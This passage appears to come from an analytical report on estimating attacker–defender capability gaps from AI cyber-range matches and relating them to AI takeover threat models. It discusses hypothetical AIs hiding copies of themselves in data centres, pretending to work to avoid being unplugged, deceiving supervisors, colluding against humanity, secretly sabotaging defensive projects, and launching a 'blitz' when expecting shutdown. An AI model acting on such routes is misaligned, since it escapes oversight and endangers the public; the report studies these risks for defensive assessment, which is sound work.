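At a win rate near 50%, the margin of error grows from 7 percentage points to 18. Adding networks therefore reduces the error more than adding runs on the same networks.

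A simple way to get reliable intervals is to draw whole networks at random from the results, with replacement, refit the ratings, and repeat this several hundred times. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* similarly resamples whole matches. With only two or three networks, no method will give a reliable interval.

Pooling can also bias the estimate itself. Balassone and colleagues ran 20 matches. The attacker won all 10 on one network and none of the 10 on the other, so the pooled win rate of 50% does not match the rate on either network.

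In a less extreme invented case, the attacker wins 10% of mirror matches on one network and 50% on another. The average is 30%, as before, so a tester who pools the runs would again calculate that the attacker needs a lead of 3.8 generations for a 90% win rate. But with that lead, the attacker wins 70% of matches on the first network and 95% on the second, or 83% on average. To average 90% across both networks, it needs a lead of 4.7 generations. Fitting a separate role advantage for each network avoids this mistake.

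### Gaps that nobody has tested

A tester who has only run matches with leads of zero and one generation has to extrapolate to a lead of 3.8 generations. The formula assumes that the attacker's chances keep rising smoothly towards 100%, but they may not. Jones's ratings stopped rising at perfect play, and Engels and colleagues allow for a level above which more general ability no longer helps.

On a cyber range, some networks may have no way in that any attacker could find in the time available. Suppose this is true of 15% of them:

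| Attacker's lead in generations (invented numbers) | No limit | At most 85% of networks can fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 68% | 65% |
| 3 | 83% | 76% |
| 4 | 91% | 81% |

Both columns fit the first two results equally well. Telling them apart at a lead of two generations would take more than 2,000 runs. In the second column, the attacker never reaches a 90% win rate, no matter how good its model is.

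The estimate can also be wrong in the other direction. A much better attacker might find a kind of attack that the tested attackers never tried, such as taking over the defender's own AI, which would sharply raise its win rate.

Testers can study larger gaps by giving the defender an old model. If today's attacker wins 81% of matches against a defender four generations behind, that is direct evidence about the effect of a four-generation gap. However, the next four generations may bring larger or smaller improvements than the last four did. An old model may also do badly for reasons unrelated to security, such as being unable to use current monitoring software.

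### What to publish

Readers should be able to redo the calculation with their own assumptions. For this they need:

- the number of wins, losses and ties for each combination of attacker, defender and network, as well as the fitted ratings
- the win condition, budgets and defender level
- the models used in mirror matches, and their results
- the assumed gain per generation, with the names of the models that define a generation
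- the largest gap tested, with a clear mark on any estimate beyond it
- how the testers calculated the intervals, and any penalty they used in fitting the ratings
- the exact version of every model, including any that judged the results
- the number of crashes, refusals and missing records, and how the testers scored them.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which reports on a contest between 22 attacking and 21 defending systems, acknowledges that nobody recorded which model judged whether the defenders still did their ordinary work. To account for crashes, it gives the results as the organisers recorded them, then without the wins that came only from a technical failure, and then without any match in which the defender had such a failure.

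These choices can matter as much as sample size. Suppose the attacker wins 30 of 40 runs, but 6 of those wins happened because the defender's software crashed. Counting those 6 runs as wins gives a win rate of 75% and a gap of 191 Elo points. Counting them as failed attacks gives 60% and 70 points, and dropping them gives 71% and 152 points. The wins are probably real if the attacker caused the crashes, but not if the testers' server ran out of memory, in which case the testers should repeat the runs.

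## From capability gaps to what a takeover would require

In the previous section's invented example, an attacker needed a lead of 3.8 model generations to win 90% of its matches. Those matches only show who wins on a test network. A *takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over human institutions against the will of the people in them, which might require a different lead.

### From a match to a takeover

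Getting from one to the other takes a series of claims, and nearly every claim adds a premise:

| Claim | Premise it adds |
|---|---|
| The attacker won 60% of matches on ten test networks | None, if the records are right |
| It would win about as often on other networks of this kind | The ten networks are typical |
| It would win about as often against real organisations | The test defenders had realistic tools, delays and budgets |
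| With a lead of 3.8 generations, it would win 90% of the time | Each generation adds as much as the ones tested |
| It could beat many organisations at once | Its resources stretch that far, and the first victims don't warn the others in time |
| It would then control what the organisations do | People can't work around the computers, for example by running a power station by hand |
| It would keep that control | Governments, armies and engineers can't take it back |
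| A takeover needs at least this lead | There is no easier route |

Testers can check the first four claims by adding networks, friction and older models. Wargames can reveal reasons to doubt the later claims, but can't measure how probable those claims are.

A route to takeover needs the lead that its hardest step requires, and an AI can choose the easiest route. Suppose the steps of one route need leads of 2, 4 and 3 generations, and those of another need 1, 3 and 2 (invented numbers). A takeover then needs a lead of 3 generations, because the AI can take the second route. Testers who measured only the hardest step of the first route would report 4, and testers who measured only its first step would report 2. The result for a single step can therefore be higher or lower than the lead a takeover needs.

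### Five steps, or one target in 100

Suppose a takeover requires five independent steps, and an AI has an 80% chance of succeeding at each. Its chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. It would need an 87% chance at each step to have a 50% chance overall.

The odds are very different if the AI needs only one success. Suppose it wants to hide copies of itself in any one of 100 data centres, and the attempts are independent. With a 3% chance at each, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰).

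The same measured gap can therefore imply very different requirements. The next table again assumes that the attacker wins 30% of matches between equal models and that each generation of lead adds 0.8 to the log-odds. In every row, the attacker wants a 90% chance of overall success.

| What the attacker needs (invented numbers) | Chance needed in each attack | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| Success against one particular target | 90% | 3.8 generations |
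| Success in all of five steps | 98% | 5.9 generations |
| Success against at least 60 of 100 targets | 66% | 1.9 generations |
| Success against at least one of 100 targets | 2.3% | None: it can be 3.6 generations behind |

Correlation changes these results. If all five steps depend on whether the AI can deceive the same group of supervisors, they will tend to succeed or fail together. With perfect correlation, the chance of completing all five is 80% instead of 33%. For the data centres, perfect correlation lowers the chance of at least one success from 95% to 3%. Correlation also lowers this chance for the water companies that all bought the same AI product.

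If the attacker can try each of the five steps twice, its chance of success at each rises to 96% and its overall chance to 82%. But if half of all first failures expose the attacker and end the attempt, the overall chance falls to 53%.

An AI also has a better chance of a takeover if it has several routes to one. With three independent routes that each have a 33% chance of success, there is a 70% chance that at least one works, provided that failing on one doesn't alert the defenders to the others. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) recommends defending in layers, so that each layer catches some of what the others miss. It adds that the layers fail if the attacker can win in any single domain that is sufficient for a takeover. That is true by definition, so an assessment has to establish whether such a domain exists.

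Defenders make a takeover harder when they recover systems. Suppose the attacker has to hold five systems at once. It takes four days on average to break into each one, and the defenders take six days on average to win it back. In the long run, the attacker holds each system 60% of the time, but all five only 8% of the time. If recovery takes 60 days, the attacker holds all five 72% of the time.

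### When both sides invest more

Matches on a cyber range use small networks and modest budgets. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance can shift as both sides invest more, even if they increase their investment at the same rate.

One of their models concerns *zero-days*, software flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. If the defender's systems contain *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender *D*, both at random, the attacker can expect to have

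*A*(1 − *D*/*N*)

zero-days. With 1,000 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the model gives:

| Flaws that each side finds | Zero-days |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90 |
| 300 | 210 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 700 | 210 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

As in the earlier budget example with one flaw per service, more searching by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Here the turning point is 500 flaws.

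Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of troops per side, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force to break through. The defender spreads its troops evenly across the crossings, while the attacker concentrates its troops. If each side has one unit, 0.8 units of attackers get through. That number rises to 1.2 when each side has two or three units, then falls to 0.8 with four and to zero with five.

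Four conditions are together enough to produce this reversal:

- A defender who fully covers a point of attack stops nearly everything there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- With less investment, the attacker is likely to find a gap.
- The attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because a ship's interceptors would get in each other's way before they could form a wall around it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, and each missile that gets past has a 50% chance of hitting the ship. The ship then takes one hit on average if both sides fire ten, and ten hits if both fire 100. For drone swarms, Garfinkel and Dafoe think an eventual shift towards defence is plausible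 but far from certain.

This makes it hard to apply a result from a small range to a whole country. Suppose each side can find 800 flaws. On a range with 1,000 flaws, the attacker ends up with 160 zero-days. In a country whose software has 100,000 flaws, it has 794, even though neither side's AI or budget has changed.

It isn't clear where real software is on this curve. The jump in Microsoft's fixes in November 2026 shows that defenders had not run out of flaws to find. But Claude's proofs for open-source libraries suggest that defenders can cover some small components almost completely, at least against crashes and memory errors. The model leaves out new flaws and has only one round. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the pattern to survive more rounds, but they haven't explored this in depth.

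The gap may also change. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told 80,000 Hours that if all AIs grow exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if they grow faster than that, a small lead widens. If capability doubles every six months, a developer three months ahead has an AI 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable.

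### Outnumbering people

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that an AI might not need to be much better than people at anything to defeat humanity if there were enough copies of it. By his estimate, the computing power that trained the first human-level AI could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money to rent more computers. If people tried to unplug them, the copies could recruit allies to rent servers for them, or pretend to be doing their usual work.

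Karnofsky assumes that AIs coordinate against humanity, and thinks the danger is greatest if they include most of the AIs that people were relying on for help. This assumption may matter more than the number of copies. If one million of 100 million copies (an invented total) turn against people and the rest help stop them, the budget ratio in copies is about 0.01. If 60 million turn, it is 1.5. A win rate against a loyal defending AI doesn't show which of these to expect.

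The number of copies is also open to question. One contributor to *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* doubts that people could manage hundreds of millions of new workers who arrive within about a year, but still finds the takeover conclusion plausible.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives more weight to the opposition an AI would face. It lists eleven factors that could decide whether an attempt to gain power succeeds, including secrecy, hacking, money and control of human labour. An AI's hacking ability has to be judged against the defences of its own time, which other AIs may have strengthened. Outperforming the best individual people isn't enough, since the AI may face large organisations with the best available technology.

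Carlsmith also expects people to respond to early failures. If an AI steals money or seizes infrastructure, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or agree on bans. These responses work like adaptive rounds with society as the defender.

They could fail if AI improves faster than people can respond, or if careful developers lose out to careless ones. A drop in incidents could also be misleading, because penalising an AI for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that developers would detect. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

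### Buterin's reply to "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", the scenario behind the AI Futures Project's exercise, has one ending in which an AI releases biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin replied in July 2025 that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, reposted the essay with answers in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and other researchers joined the discussion.

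Engineered disease is one of three kinds of attack Buterin discusses. He suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, early testing threefold and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut transmission 18-fold, so a person who would otherwise infect 15 others would infect about 0.8 on average, and the disease would die out. But if people adopt the measures only partially, so that they cover half of all contacts, each case would still infect about eight people.

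Buterin expects software developers to eventually find nearly all dangerous bugs before release, which corresponds to the bottom of the zero-day table. To protect people against manipulation, he wants them to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. He doesn't expect a clean victory for humans, but he thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already has a powerful position.

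Several of the answers are about friction and timing more than technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why nobody has built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis if defensive AI stays ahead. Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly rival AI could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, but fears defenders six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson thinks a six-month lag might be fine because physical infrastructure takes years to roll out.

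Kokotajlo also doubts that resilience is enough. Even if France protected its power grid from hacking, it would still have to defeat an army of robots that the AI had built in the world's two largest economies. A cyber exercise can't show whether resilience would be enough, because that depends on who controls the factories.

### When defenders can't rely on their AI

Most of the tests in earlier sections assume that the defender's AI tries to help. In response to Buterin's essay, Abram Demski objects that the best AIs in "AI 2027" all belong to one coalition, which would also develop any defensive technology. Those AIs could fail to produce it or produce poor versions.

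Davidson suggests that the developer could check for sabotage by asking the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and having human experts write their own list. If the experts think of a great idea that the AI missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo expects people to disagree about which ideas are best, so an AI could put effort into impressive projects and neglect the ones that would stop it.

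Lukas Finnveden thinks that several misaligned AIs could collude to overthrow humanity and share the gains. Davidson replies that one of them might do better by informing on the rest, because people can offer it legally enforceable deals, while an AI planning to break the law is a less credible partner.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the attacker wins 10% of the time when the defender's AI is loyal and 90% when it secretly helps the attacker. If there is a 20% chance that it is disloyal, the attacker's overall chance is

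0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%

More than two thirds of this comes from the disloyal case. Testers can estimate the 90% by secretly instructing the defender's AI to sabotage the defence. They can't estimate the 20% that way, because it depends on the goals of AI systems that don't exist yet.

Even a loyal AI may have to fight under stricter rules than its attacker. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a defending AI has to obey the law, while an attacking AI can break into servers and pay people with stolen money. A security company has few legal options outside its clients' systems, and the police may have to wait until the attacker breaks a law. But defenders may get public funding and help from the authorities. Testers can measure how much the legal limits weaken the defense by forbidding the defender to touch outside servers in half of the runs.

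### What an exercise could settle

| Disagreement | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Can defenders find nearly all the serious flaws first? | Contests on the same software with growing budgets for both sides |
| Is it safe for defenders to be three or six months behind? | Matches in which the defender uses older models |
| Would people notice an AI that sabotages their defences? | Exercises with a planted saboteur, though a future AI may be harder to catch |
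| Would AIs side with each other or accept deals from people? | Experiments with current models, as weak evidence about later ones |
| Would leaders trust the most capable AI? | Wargames, for the reasons they might or might not |
| Will rival AI companies stay independent of each other? | Political and legal analysis |
| How fast could anyone build air filters, robots or factories? | Production records and engineering studies |

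The test in the second row looks like the best use of money, because Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about a lag that testers can reproduce with existing models, at least for the digital part of an attack.

### Capabilities needed against any defender

Some requirements hardly depend on who is defending. To keep control without people's consent, an AI needs electricity, working computers and some way to get physical work done. Carlsmith notes that chip factories cost billions of dollars and that some research requires laboratories and physical experiments. An AI that loses track of its plans after a week would probably fail to meet these requirements even if nobody opposed it.

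A static test is appropriate here. For example, testers could ask an AI to manage a small data centre for a month, including repairs and purchases, with nobody interfering. If the AI can't do this, weak cyber defences elsewhere won't make up for it.

The test should allow the AI to hire people, though. The AIs that Karnofsky describes can get people to do what the AIs can't, by paying, persuading or threatening them, so a test without human help would overstate the capability a takeover requires. An AI may also attack without being able to keep control, and the attack could still do great damage. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a "blitz" by an AI that expects its developers to shut it down and gambles on a small chance of success.

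### A model statement

Here is an invented result, with a version that the data support and one that claims too much:

| Part of the statement | Supported version | Overclaimed version |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Keep administrator rights on a 30-machine office network for 72 hours | Take over a company |
| Defender level | Supervised: an AI drafts commands and two analysts approve them | "AI-powered defenders" |
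| Friction | One-hour wait for approval; 20% of known flaws unpatched | Not mentioned |
| Budget ratio | 10, in dollars | Not mentioned |
| Rounds | Both sides adapt for five rounds, then play one match on each of 40 new networks | Not mentioned |
| Probability | The attacker won 14 of 40 matches, or 35% (95% interval: 22% to 50%) | "AI beats AI-powered defenders a third of the time" |
| Gap | The attacker's AI was one generation ahead. Winning 90% would take a lead of about 4.5 generations, or anywhere from 3.6 to 6.6 depending on the gain per generation. The largest lead tested was two | "AI will win reliably within four generations" |
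| Untested premises | The attacker can beat many organisations at once, control what they do and keep that control; the defenders' AI is loyal; there is no easier route | None |
| Conclusion | This attacker is a serious threat to offices with similar defences. The result sets no minimum capability for a takeover | "AI will be able to take over within four generations" |

That AI-assisted defenders win about two thirds of the time does not show that a takeover is a long way off. An attacker with a 35% chance of winning on each of ten independent networks has a 99% chance of winning on at least one.
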